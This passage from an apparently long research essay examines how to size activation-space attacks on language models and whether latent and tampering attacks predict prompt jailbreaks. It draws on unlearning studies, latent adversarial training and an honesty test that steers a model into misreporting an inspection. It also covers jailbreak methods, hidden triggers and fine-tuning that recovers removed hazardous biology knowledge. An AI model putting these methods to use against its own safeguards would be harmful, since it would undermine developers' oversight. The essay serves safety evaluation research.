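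Other work starts from the shifts that prompts cause. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) computes the difference in activations with and without an added instruction, and trains a steering method to imitate it in cases where the instruction worked. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) finds that simple operations, such as adding a fixed vector, recover most of a prompt's effect on activations, and suggests that steering may succeed partly by approximating what prompts do. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves a limit on how much the attention outputs of a steered model and a prompted one can differ. The limit shrinks to zero as the model's query (the vector that determines which tokens attention draws on) approaches a set where the two outputs are equal. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) goes further and treats steering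 and examples in the prompt as two ways to shift the same belief, which Mishra and colleagues dispute. These results strongly suggest that steering and prompting are related, but they concern steering that resembles prompting, and an optimised latent attack need not resemble it.

An evaluator can check how natural a steered state is. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a shift relative to how much activations naturally vary in that direction. If activations typically vary by 10 units in one direction and 0.5 in another, a 4-unit push is 0.4 times the typical variation in the first and 8 times in the second. The method treats an activation as natural if it falls within the distance that contains 95% of natural examples. But it first compresses the activations to the directions in which they vary most, so it could miss a push in a direction where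 they hardly vary.

Staying near natural activations also seems to produce more natural output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steered along the curved surface on which natural activations lie, instead of in a straight line, and got outputs closer to those of an unsteered model. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the loss of ability in steered models by assuming that abilities decline as steering pushes activations off that surface.

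For an honesty test, the evaluator could therefore collect prompts that pressure the model to misreport an inspection, and measure how far each one moves the activation along the direction of her attack. If the largest shift is 6 units and the attack needs 8, she can't use the sceptics' theorem to dismiss the attack. If the largest shift is 0.1 units, the attack is probably weak evidence of what users can do, though a prompt she didn't try might still move the activation further or make the model lie in another way.

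## Whether the size of a perturbation means anything

An evaluator can compare a 6-unit shift caused by a prompt with an 8-unit attack because both are measured in the same model at the same layer. It is harder to tell whether 8 units is a lot, or whether a model that breaks at 8 units is less honest than another that breaks at 20. To compare the two models, she needs a unit that means the same thing in both. Several are available, and the choice of unit can change which model looks more robust.

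### Why plain length is arbitrary

Measuring a perturbation by its length ‖δ‖, the obvious unit, is a problem because a developer could change every length in a model without changing anything the model does.

Most current models normalise the running vector before each attention or feed-forward step reads it. In the simplest version, the model divides the vector by the typical size of its entries:

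norm(*h*) = *h* / √(average of *h*ᵢ²)

If *h* becomes ten times as long, the divisor also becomes ten times as large, and the step reads exactly what it read before. Now take a finished model, multiply every starting vector by 10, and multiply by 10 the weights that write each step's output. Each step still reads the same normalised vector, so each layer comes to

10 × old vector + 10 × attention output + 10 × feed-forward output = 10 × new vector

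The running vector is now ten times as long at every layer. A last normalisation before the token scores removes the factor, so the rescaled copy gives the same probabilities as the original on every prompt. (This ignores a tiny constant that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero.)

In the valve example, the original model broke at 8 units and the copy at 80. Measured by perturbation length alone, the copy is ten times as robust, although no user could tell the two models apart. Developers don't rescale models like this on purpose, but nothing in training fixes the scale, so two models trained separately can easily end up with different scales.

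### Multiples of the activation's length

Dividing the length of a push by the typical length of an activation removes this problem, because both lengths grow tenfold in the rescaled copy. Korznikov and colleagues did this, using pushes between 0.75 and 2 times the average length at the layer. The push in the valve attack was 8 units long, against an average activation length of 100, a ratio of 0.08.

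Normalisation discards the activation's length and keeps its direction, so a push affects the next layer only by turning the activation. A push at right angles to the activation, with a ratio of ρ, turns it by arctan ρ and shrinks the original activation's contribution to the normalised vector to 1/√(1 + ρ²) of its previous size.

| Push as a multiple of activation length | Turn | Strength of the original activation in what the next layer reads |
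|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 5° | 99.7% |
| 0.75 | 37° | 80% |
| 1 | 45° | 71% |
| 2 | 63° | 45% |

Random vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given activation, so adding them turned the activations in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments by roughly 37 to 63 degrees. That is a lot of interference, even if the model still writes fluent English.

The ratio leaves out direction, which matters most. In the valve example, the model reaches even odds at a ratio of 0.08 in the steepest direction and about 5 in a random one. The ratio also doesn't make layers fully comparable. When Korznikov and colleagues pushed Llama-3-8B in random directions, scaling each push to its layer, the pushes were most effective at layer 15, around the middle of the network, and much less effective in late layers.

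Much of an activation's length may have nothing to do with the prompt, so a perturbation can look harmless relative to the whole activation but be large relative to the part that varies with the prompt. Suppose activations are 100 units long, with a 99-unit component that is the same for every prompt. The part that varies is then √(100² − 99²), or about 14 units. An 8-unit push is 8% of the activation's length but 57% of the part that varies.

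### A "minor" shift as long as the activation

For each activation *h*, Gu and colleagues rescale a vector δ to the activation's own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

δ′ = μ(*h*) + σ(*h*) × (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

This fixes the length of the push. The variance of a list of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, so for any vector *x* with *d* entries

‖*x*‖² = *d* × (μ² + σ²)

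The vectors δ′ and *h* have the same number of entries, mean and standard deviation, so they have exactly the same length.

Giving a random vector the same mean and variance as *h* also gives it the same length. For example, if *h* is (1, 3, 5, 7), it has a mean of 4, a variance of 5 and a squared length of 84. Shifting and scaling the random vector (2, −1, 0, −1) to match that mean and variance gives about (7.65, 2.17, 4, 2.17), whose squared length is also 84.

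The ratio for these "minor" shifts is therefore exactly 1. If the average entry of an activation is close to zero, such a shift turns the activation by about 45 degrees. The gradient-based version uses the same scaling, so it has the same length. Relative to the activation, both are 12.5 times as large as the push that breaks the valve example.

Gu and colleagues justify the scaling by saying that it keeps the perturbation statistically in line with the model's own activations. This is true only in a weak sense, because randomly shuffling the 4,096 entries of an activation would preserve its mean, spread and length but destroy its meaning. The perturbed activation *h* + δ′ doesn't match even on these statistics, since its mean is twice that of *h* and its spread is typically about 1.4 times as large.

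The method needs no tuning for each model and still works after the tenfold rescaling, but it tests only one perturbation strength. To find a minimum breaking perturbation, the evaluator would have to multiply δ′ by a factor and lower that factor until the attack stopped working. The gradient-based formula includes such a factor, which Gu and colleagues leave at 1.

### Standard deviations of ordinary prompts

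An evaluator can also measure a perturbation δ by how unusual the resulting activations would be. As with the Mahalanobis distance, she divides its length by the natural variation in its direction, which gives ‖δ‖ / *s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of ordinary prompts' activations along that direction.

Suppose that ordinary prompts vary along the valve attack's direction with a standard deviation of 2 units, which makes the attack 4 standard deviations long. If the variation followed a normal distribution, about one prompt in 32,000 would fall at least that far in the direction that produces the lie. A test of 500 prompts would almost certainly include none, but a billion queries a day would include about 32,000. If the standard deviation were 0.2 units instead, the attack would be 40 standard deviations long, and ordinary prompts would never come near it.

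Unlike the ratio to activation length, this unit makes different directions comparable, but it depends entirely on the prompts the evaluator chooses. Activations on recipe questions will vary very little along a direction related to inspection reports, so measuring against them will make the attack look enormous. The one-in-32,000 figure is even less reliable because it depends on the far tail of a distribution that nobody has checked, and real activations may have much fatter tails than assumed.

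Standard deviations work worst as a unit for hidden triggers, such as the factors of RSA-2048. No ordinary prompt contains these factors, so activations on ordinary prompts may hardly vary along the direction that records their presence. The trigger could then be hundreds of standard deviations away, and an evaluator who set her budget at 10 would never reach it. In a sense that distance is accurate, since no one today can write a prompt that reaches the trigger, but latent attacks were meant to find exactly this kind of failure.

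### The dose that leaves other abilities intact

An evaluator could instead compare the size of a perturbation with how much the model can tolerate. She increases the perturbation along her attack direction until scores on unrelated exams drop by a set amount, say one point, and calls that size *D*. She then reports the size at which the model starts to misbehave, divided by *D*. If *D* is 20 units and the model starts to lie at 8, the ratio is 0.4. If it starts to lie only at 30, the ratio is 1.5, and the lie may be just one symptom of a model that no longer works.

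Plotting exam scores next to harmful replies at each dose goes some way towards answering the objection that a hard enough push breaks anything. Korznikov and colleagues sensibly told their judge to count incoherent replies as safe, so measured harm falls at very high doses because the model has stopped making sense. The plot would also show where this begins.

The ratio can mislead when one model tolerates perturbations better than another in general. Suppose two models both start to lie at 8 units, but the developer of the second trained it to cope with noise, so its exam scores hold up to 40 units instead of 20. Its ratio is 0.2, against 0.4 for the first, so its honesty looks half as robust even though the same size of push makes it lie. The value of *D* also depends on the exams, the tolerance and the direction, so two laboratories could easily get different ratios for the same model.

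### Doses as examples in the prompt

None of these units has much to do with what a user could do. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a preprint from November 2025, offers a unit that does. Its central claim is that steering a model and showing it examples in the prompt both shift the log-odds of a behaviour, and that the two shifts are additive.

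The argument starts by treating the model as having some degree of belief in a concept, such as "the speaker here has a psychopathic personality". By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of that belief are the prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence in the prompt. Each example in which the speaker answers like a psychopath adds evidence.

Steering, on this account, changes the prior. If the concept corresponds to a direction *d* in activation space, and its log-odds rise at a steady rate along that direction, then replacing an activation *h* with *h* + *md* adds a constant multiple of *m* to the log-odds, whatever the prompt says. In the simplest version, where every example carries the same weight,

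log-odds = *b* + *am* + *gN*

where *b* is the starting point, *m* the steering dose, *N* the number of examples, and *a* and *g* what one unit of dose and one example are worth.

In the valve example, each unit of steering shifts the log-odds by 0.5, so 8 units shift them by 4. Suppose the prompt instead contains earlier exchanges in which the assistant reports that a failed part passed, and each exchange shifts the log-odds by 0.25. Then 16 exchanges shift the log-odds by the same amount as 8 units of steering.

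Real examples have diminishing returns. Earlier work had found that a model's predictions improve with more examples according to a power law, and the full equation includes this:

log-odds = *b* + *am* + γ*N*ᵏ

with *k* between 0 and 1. Let γ be 1 and *k* be 0.5. Sixteen examples still contribute √16 = 4, so they still match 8 units of steering. But 16 units shift the log-odds by 8, and matching that takes 64 examples rather than 32. There is no fixed exchange rate. If the prompt already contains 16 examples, the next 8 units of steering are worth 48 more.

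The same equation gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

*N*\* = [−(*b* + *am*) / γ]^(1/*k*)

In the valve case, making the model dishonest takes 16 examples without steering, 4 examples with 4 units of steering and none with 8 units. Steering 4 units towards honesty raises the number to 36. An evaluator could therefore measure a partial push by the number of examples it replaces.

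*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* tests the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered five sets of 1,000 questions about whether a statement was something it would say. Each set was based on a persona, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist, whose answer was "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the rest. The prompt included 0 to 128 examples of the persona's answers before the test question, combined with 33 steering doses. The paper fitted the equation's four constants to the averages.

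The predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 on steering doses held out from the fit. The equation also predicted the switching point *N*\*, with correlations of 0.97 in Llama and Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. It fitted Llama-3.1-70B about as closely, although the larger model needed only a few examples to take on a persona. In a separate task, where Llama had to learn scrambled labels for financial sentences, the correlation was 0.96.

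The fit held for steering magnitudes between −3 and 3 on the psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism questions, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two sets about nihilism. At larger magnitudes, up to the maximum of 10, the probability of the persona's answer drifted back towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. Adding examples raises that probability until it levels off, so no number of examples is equivalent to a very large steering magnitude.

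For a closed model this is still the most informative of the units, because a user can paste 16 fake exchanges into a prompt. It also changes when developers add defences. If a developer trains the model to give such examples less weight, so that γ falls from 1 to 0.25, the 8-unit push becomes equivalent to 256 examples. The number rises because users now need more examples to get the same result, though the model's activations may be just as easy to push as before.

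The evidence is narrow, however. The equation describes averages over many questions, and a steering vector can have a much larger effect on one question than on another. The equation also didn't fit some models. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct, so a dose can't be converted into a number of examples for that model.

A side experiment in the paper suggests that the two methods are less alike inside the model than the equation implies. Steering vectors built from prompts with examples pointed in a noticeably different direction from vectors built from prompts without them, and had a weaker effect when the vectors were the same length.

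### Bits of control

Size can also mean how much freedom the attacker had. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) measures an attack by the number of bits the attacker can choose. Its linear law had already appeared in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023).

The experiment used prompts of random tokens and tried to force the model to continue with a random string of *t* tokens. The attack optimised a perturbation to the activations of the first *a* tokens, just after the model had looked up their starting vectors. Let *t*ₘₐₓ be the length of target at which the attack got half of the tokens right. Fort found that

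*t*ₘₐₓ = κ*a*

where κ is a constant for each model. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, control of one token's activation was enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output, and control of eight dictated about 910. If the attacker may change only a fraction *f* of the entries, and one perturbation has to work on *n* prompts at once, the law becomes

*t*ₘₐₓ = κ*fa* / *n*

When a single perturbation of one token had to work on eight prompts, for instance, it could dictate about 17 tokens in each.

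Fort then converts this into bits. In the smallest model, an activation has 512 entries of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes about 15.6 bits, and by changing one activation the attacker could control 24.2 output tokens, or 378 bits. The attacker therefore needed about 22 bits of activation for each bit of output (8,192 / 378). This ratio, the attack resistance, was between 15 and 25 in five models of the same family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Fort calls the ratio remarkably stable, though it reached 49 in one of Microsoft's Phi models.

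The same calculation works for prompts. In the smallest model, a search that replaced tokens one at a time had to replace about eight to force a single output token, or 8.3 bits of input per bit of output. The activation attack was about 200 times as powerful per token, but less efficient per bit by a factor of 2.6. Fort finds the difference in efficiency unsurprising, since the model was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. Part of the difference may also come from how the bits are counted. Fort suspects that models don't use all 16 bits of each number, and if only 8 of them mattered, the activation attack would need about 11 bits of input per bit of output.

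The number of bits in a perturbation doesn't measure how far it moves the activations, and the method doesn't limit that distance. In the paper's example attack, changing 25 of the 1,024 entries in the first token's vector made the model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle". The 25 printed changes have a combined length of about 18 units, but we can't tell whether that is small or large without knowing the usual length of that model's vectors.

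The law does show that an optimised attack with no cap on its size should break any model, honest or not. Fort's figures imply that forcing one chosen word takes about 21 of the 512 entries in one activation of the smallest model. An evaluator who can set all 512 has many times the control she needs to make a model write "passed". Success under such an attack would be evidence about honesty only if the measured resistances were very different.

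Counting bits also reveals a weakness in universal perturbations. Suppose an evaluator optimises one perturbation to make a model give the wrong one-word answer to 100 questions. If the law held for 100 prompts (the experiments went up to 8), one activation in the 1.4-billion-parameter model could determine all 100 answers separately, so the perturbation might simply encode those answers. By contrast, someone who tries 110 combinations of layer and dose for a ready-made steering vector makes a choice worth only about 7 bits. That is far too little to encode 100 answers, so if the vector works, it probably acts on something the questions have in common.

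### How to cap an attack

An evaluator who caps the size of perturbations has to decide how to measure it. Jermyn wanted the "surgeon" in his training scheme to change no more than about 10% of the numbers in a layer, and to change each only modestly. Adding 5 to a number might be acceptable, but adding a billion would not. He suggested starting with tight limits and loosening them as the model improved.

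A commenter objected to limiting the change to each number separately. The RSA-2048 model might record whether the factors are present in a single number that is tiny on ordinary inputs and very large when the factors appear. A surgeon limited to small changes could not make that number large directly. It would have to find small changes earlier in the network that add up to a large one, which might be as hard as finding the factors. The commenter proposed limiting the total change instead, so that the surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones.

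The commenter first suggested adding up the absolute sizes of the changes (the L1 norm). With an L1 budget of 8, the surgeon can change one number by 8, which is a push of length 8, or change all 4,096 numbers by about 0.002 each, which is a push of length 0.125. The budget therefore allows a concentrated edit to be 64 times as long as an evenly spread one, which suits a model whose switch is in one place.

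An L1 budget suits steering vectors badly because they usually spread over many entries. It also depends on the model's choice of axes, which is arbitrary, since a developer could rotate the whole activation space and adjust the weights to match without changing the output. Plain length (the L2 norm), which the commenter mentioned as an alternative, stays the same under rotation. The commenter also suggested counting edits in later layers more heavily, because someone editing the activations can most easily write in the bad answer there.

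Jermyn replied that he would like to derive the cap from the model's weights, by calculating how much the layers can amplify an input. This method would still work after the tenfold rescaling, because the weights that write each output grow along with the activations. But worst-case amplification factors multiply from layer to layer, as they do in a proof of a guaranteed floor, so by layer 15 the cap would probably rule out almost nothing.

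### Many tokens, many layers

Every unit so far measures a perturbation at one point in the model, but most attacks perturb many points. Gu and colleagues perturb the activation before each new token, and their success rates rise as replies get longer. The perturbed model's token probabilities also move steadily further from the normal model's as the reply continues. Two tests that use the same perturbation but cut replies off at 50 and 500 tokens will therefore give different results.

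Measuring the combined length of all the pushes doesn't solve this. If an attack covers four times as many tokens with the same push at each, the combined length only doubles, but by Fort's law the attacker can control four times as much output. An evaluator who holds the combined length fixed would therefore give an attack on many tokens more control than an attack on few.

Later layers can also undo a push. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate how happy, sad or frightening a short story was after each sentence, and tried to shift the ratings by steering. One kind of vector came from a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict the ratings from the activations. Adding this kind of vector at a single layer did almost nothing, because later layers corrected for it, but adding vectors at seven layers at once worked. Average-difference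 vectors worked at a single layer.

Testing the probe vector at only one layer would have made the model look very hard to steer, but the size of the seven-layer perturbation is also hard to assess. Each layer adds to the running vector, so seven pushes of length *s* in the same direction move it by up to 7*s* if nothing corrects them. If corrections cancel each push as it arrives, the vector may never be much more than *s* from where it would have been. Because the summed pushes can be much larger than the actual displacement, a careful report would give the push at each layer, the number of layers and the measured displacement at the last one.

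### Ranking two models

The choice of unit affects more than how large a single attack looks. Suppose we find the smallest push that makes each of two models lie. Activations are about 100 units long in model A and about 400 in model B. Across ordinary prompts, they vary along the attack direction by 2 units in A and 10 in B.

| Unit | Model A | Model B | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain length | 8 | 20 | B |
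| Share of activation length | 8% | 5% | A |
| Standard deviations of ordinary prompts | 4 | 2 | A |
| Share of the largest dose that leaves abilities intact | 40% (8 of 20) | 80% (20 of 25) | B |
| Examples in the prompt | 16 | 9 | A |

We can ignore the first row because its scale is arbitrary. The other rows measure different things, and their relevance depends on who might attack the model. If the public can only send text, the standard deviations and the examples are the most relevant because both are based on what prompts do, and A does better on both. Someone who has stolen the weights can use a perturbation of any size and cares mainly whether the model still works once it has stopped being honest. B is slightly better protected against that attacker because its abilities begin to fail soon after it starts to lie.

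Evaluators rarely know in advance which comparison a reader will want to make. They can let readers convert between units by publishing four measurements: the size of the perturbation at each layer and token, the average activation length there, the spread of activations on ordinary prompts along the attack direction, and the perturbation size at which exam scores fall.

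## Whether failure under latent attack predicts failure under prompts

A well-chosen unit lets an evaluator rank models by how hard they are to break with latent attacks. For a closed model, the ranking matters only if models that break easily under latent attack also tend to break under prompts. Mishra and colleagues' theorem about exact internal states can't settle whether they do. The main evidence comes from Che and colleagues, who attacked 65 models in both ways.

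### Sixty-five versions of one model

All 65 models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues tried to make the model forget biology that could help someone build a weapon, which is called unlearning. They used eight unlearning methods and saved eight snapshots from each during training, which gave 64 models. The 65th was a public release built with TAR, one of the eight methods. They measured forgetting with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on that material. The original model gets 70% of the questions right, and guessing would get about 25%.

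They then ran 11 attacks on the models, five of them input-space attacks. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to choose tokens, while BEAST searches for likely-looking strings without using gradients. In PAIR, a second language model writes extra text and revises it based on how well it worked. The fifth attack is a handwritten opening that presents the questions as an answer key checked by experts.

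The other six attacks tamper with the model. One perturbs the embeddings (the starting vectors of the tokens), one perturbs the activations at layer 5, and four change the weights. Pruning deletes the 15% of weights that matter least. Benign fine-tuning briefly trains the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Two adversarial fine-tuning attacks briefly train it on biology papers, one through a small add-on (LoRA) and the other by adjusting all the weights.

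The latent attack is narrower than those of Gu and colleagues or Korznikov and colleagues. It perturbs only the tokens of the line that introduces the exam, and the same perturbation has to work on every question. Che and colleagues made all their attacks universal in this way to rule out forced answers. They also capped the length of the perturbation and recorded the exam score. They didn't look for the smallest perturbation that works, so their results can't show whether its size predicts anything.

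Developing the latent attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, compared with at least 5,120 forward passes for GCG, although BEAST needed only 630. If latent and prompt attacks did measure the same weakness, an evaluator could save a good deal of computing by using the latent one.

### What rose and fell together

Che and colleagues scored each attack by how much it raised a model's exam accuracy. The gains from the embedding attack, the latent attack, pruning and benign fine-tuning all correlated positively with the gains from prompts. This is the most direct support for using latent attacks as a proxy for prompt attacks. Because the 65 models aren't independent, the *p* values aren't a reliable measure of statistical significance, and Che and colleagues say they use them only for "geometric intuition".

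They also asked how many separate weaknesses the 11 attacks were exploiting. Principal component analysis finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three components explained 89% of the variation, compared with the 27% (3/11) expected if the attacks' scores were uncorrelated and varied equally. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk on the paper, Casper (2025) took this as some evidence that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

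But the figure is weaker evidence about latent attacks than it seems. The five prompt attacks correlate with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so they behave almost like one attack, which alone would reduce the number of components. The first component appears to separate adversarial fine-tuning from everything else. Correlations between tampering attacks and prompt attacks are more varied and generally weaker. However, when Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by similarity, the latent attack was closer to the prompt attacks than the two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning were to each other.

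Much of the correlation could also arise because an attack can recover only the accuracy a model has lost, and some snapshots have lost more than others. Suppose three snapshots have lost 5, 20 and 40 points of accuracy, and a latent attack always recovers half of the loss while a prompt recovers a tenth. The gains are 2.5, 10 and 20 points for the latent attack and 0.5, 2 and 4 for the prompt. They correlate perfectly, although no snapshot protects its knowledge better than another. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models that had unlearned well, which should reduce this effect but probably doesn't remove it. Comparing the share of lost accuracy that each attack recovers would be a better test.

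The number of models is also smaller than it looks. Snapshots from one training run resemble each other, and if their results correlate at 0.8, then 64 snapshots are worth only about 10 independent models:

64 / (1 + 7 × 0.8) ≈ 10

### Adding to what prompts already show

An evaluator can always run some prompt attacks, so a latent attack is useful as a predictor only if it improves on predictions made from those attacks alone. Che and colleagues tested this by fitting formulas that use the results of a few other attacks to predict how well the strongest prompt attack works on a model. They checked each formula on models from an unlearning method left out of the fitting.

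Formulas with three attacks as predictors explained 77% of the variation when they used only prompts and 82% when they could also use tampering. The five most accurate combinations all included at least one tampering attack. Three used adversarial fine-tuning with LoRA, two used the embedding attack, and none used the attack on layer 5.

Part of the five-point gain may come from having more combinations to choose from. There are 10 ways to pick three of the five prompt attacks, and 165 once the six tampering attacks are added. The gain compares the best combination from each set, and the best of 165 will tend to beat the best of 10 even if the extra attacks add little information.

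Che and colleagues argue that the gain from adding tampering attacks is more likely an underestimate. The two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, work in similar ways and correlate at 0.88, so one predicts the other unusually well, whereas a new jailbreak might resemble neither. This is a fair point, but it concerns attacks that nobody has tested. Adding tampering attacks didn't consistently help predict the average success of prompt attacks, as opposed to the worst case.

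### The ceiling comes from fine-tuning

The paper's best-known result is that tampering gives a conservative estimate of what prompts can do. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two adversarial fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and the result doesn't extend to latent attacks.

To get closer to an unforeseen attack, Che and colleagues used a proprietary prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Adversarial fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, and only those for pruning and benign fine-tuning were still clear.

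These two survived even though they only disturb the model and don't search for harmful behaviour. Perhaps failures under prompts and under tampering both reflect a model's general sensitivity to disturbance, in which case a random perturbation might predict prompt failures as well as an optimised one. The experiment didn't test this, since none of its 11 attacks added random vectors to activations.

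For the best snapshot from each method, the exam scores were as follows. "Best" is the highest score after any attack of that kind.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
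| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Tampering recovered more than 30 points from every method except TAR, while prompts recovered at most 14. Across the eight methods, the two sets of gains correlate at only about 0.4. ELM had the largest gains under both kinds of attack, while TAR had almost none under prompts and small ones under tampering. The other six methods ranked differently under the two attacks. RMU, for example, had the smallest tampering gain after TAR but the second-largest prompt gain.

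In becoming robust, TAR also lost most of its ability to write. It scored 0.12 out of 1 on MT-Bench, a test of long answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model. It may resist attacks because it can barely write fluently.

A high ceiling may mean that the model is vulnerable to prompts nobody has tried, or that fine-tuning can do things no prompt can. Later work with prompts helps a little to separate these explanations. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used prompt attacks to test eight unlearning methods on three families of models. Putting Hindi filler text before the question recovered 57.3% accuracy from a model unlearned with ELM, well above the 38% reached by the best prompt attack in Che and colleagues' tests. The tampering result had, in effect, correctly predicted ELM's weakness to prompts. But RMU held up well in Jang and colleagues' tests, although tampering had brought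 it back to 57%. The two experiments used different models, so this is only a rough check.

Fine-tuning might also raise exam scores by teaching the model biology. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that evaluators should minimise the information that their own prompts and weight changes add to a model. Some of the fine-tuning attacks trained on the same kind of hazardous biology papers that the models were supposed to forget. But another took a single training step on 64 texts of harmless biology, and accuracy rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A model seems unlikely to learn that much in one step, so most of the knowledge was probably still there. The concern about teaching the model biology also applies, more weakly, to the latent attack, which Che and colleagues optimised on 64 exam questions.

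The predictions also carried over poorly to a different exam, the AISI's own test of dangerous biology. Scores on that exam and WMDP-Bio correlated at 0.64 across the models. Che and colleagues removed the part of the AISI score that the WMDP-Bio score could account for, then checked whether tampering success predicted the rest. It did so only weakly, again except for pruning and benign fine-tuning. If tampering tests lose most of their predictive power between two biology exams, we can't assume that tests that predict failures in biology will also predict lying.

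### Nine models and their refusals

Most of the study measures what a model can be made to recall, which is a capability. In a much smaller part that concerns a disposition, Che and colleagues attacked nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and recorded how much the attacks increased compliance with harmful requests. The nine were the original model, seven versions trained further to refuse, and one "uncensored" version that its makers had trained to comply with everything.

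Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on eight of the nine models, all but the uncensored one. But Che and colleagues found no clear evidence that tampering success and prompt success were correlated. They attribute this to the small sample, which is reasonable. With nine models, even a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.87, a range that includes both no correlation and a strong one.

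They also tried Cascade, a multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs and the strongest prompt attack in the refusal experiments. The success of the tampering attacks correlated well with Cascade's, but Cascade was the one prompt attack in those experiments that adversarial fine-tuning did not generally beat. A developer who used fine-tuning to estimate an upper limit on jailbreak success would have set it too low for some of these models.

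The correlation with Cascade is also based on nine models. One is the uncensored model, which complies even without an attack, so no attack can raise its compliance much. If the other eight all had large gains, this one model could make any two attacks look correlated.

Three components explained 96% of the variation among the nine models, compared with 89% for unlearning. But nine models can have at most eight components after centring, so a few will explain much of the variation even in data with no real structure.

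### Other model families

Che and colleagues warn that models not derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct may behave differently. The relationship between failure under latent attack and failure under prompts could also differ in a model with ten times as many parameters, or in one that reasons at length before answering.

Newer work covers more models but mainly addresses tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) evaluates 21 open-weight models against nine tampering threats, including attacks on activations, and tunes each attack separately for each model, which a fair comparison between model families requires. The most severe threat was typically jailbreak-tuning, in which the attacker fine-tunes a model to respond to a jailbreak. This fits the earlier finding that changes to the weights do more damage than changes to the activations. A benchmark like this could help test whether failure under latent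 attack predicts failure under prompts across model families, if someone also ran a matching set of prompt attacks on the same models.

### Training against one attack and testing with another

Latent adversarial training offers a different kind of evidence. If training a model to withstand perturbed activations also protects it from prompts it has never seen, failures under the two kinds of attack presumably share a cause. Three papers from 2024 reported this protection.

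*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues) compared training under latent attack with ordinary adversarial training on perturbed inputs. In image classification, text classification and text generation, latent training usually produced models that were more robust to kinds of attack not used in training and performed better on clean data. Sheshadri and colleagues then used a targeted version of latent training. Their models resisted jailbreaks better than models trained with R2D2, which trains on prompt attacks, and took orders of magnitude less compute to train.

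*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, by Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, provides some of the evidence from other model families. The researchers trained Gemma, Phi, Mistral, Zephyr and Llama models with 2 to 7 billion parameters to withstand continuous perturbations of their embeddings, using only vectors that no text would produce. Prompt attacks such as GCG and PAIR then succeeded much less often, although the training had never included them.

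The protection could come from something other than a shared weakness. Training a model to refuse under attack can make it refuse more often in general, even when requests are harmless, and this alone could make it more resistant to adversarial prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues' control model helps address this because it received refusal training without the latent attacks, so any extra robustness in the other model should come from the perturbations.

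Even if latent adversarial training reliably reduced jailbreaks, that wouldn't show that a latent attack can rank models by safety. Suppose the training lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 30% to 10% on every model, however robust each was to latent attacks beforehand. The earlier robustness scores would not predict which model is safer. Training experiments show what happens when a developer changes one model, but an evaluator usually wants to compare several finished models.

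Later results are mixed. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model with latent adversarial training withstood the forced opening word but failed under steering, so the training had given it almost no protection against a different kind of latent attack.

Unlearning gives a less encouraging example. Che and colleagues added latent adversarial training to RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. The best prompt attack reached 39% with the extra training and 34% without it, and the best tampering attack reached 64% and 57% (lower is better). Most of this gap existed before any attack, because the model with the extra training had unlearned less (32% against 26%). The prompt attack added about the same amount to both models, 7 points with the extra training and 8 without. So the extra training did not obviously harm robustness, but it also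 didn't produce the improvement that Sheshadri and colleagues had reported for unlearning.

Casper, a co-author of both of those 2024 papers on latent adversarial training, said in April 2025 that the method had improved the numbers but hadn't solved the problem as he had hoped. He had put it aside and turned to tampering as a way of evaluating models. He now thinks that resistance to brief fine-tuning could be the basis of a safety case for a closed model, because fine-tuning has done at least as well as any other way of drawing out harmful capabilities. His argument supports testing models by changing their weights, but it gives evaluators no particular reason to trust tests that change activations.

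### Who the model thinks is asking

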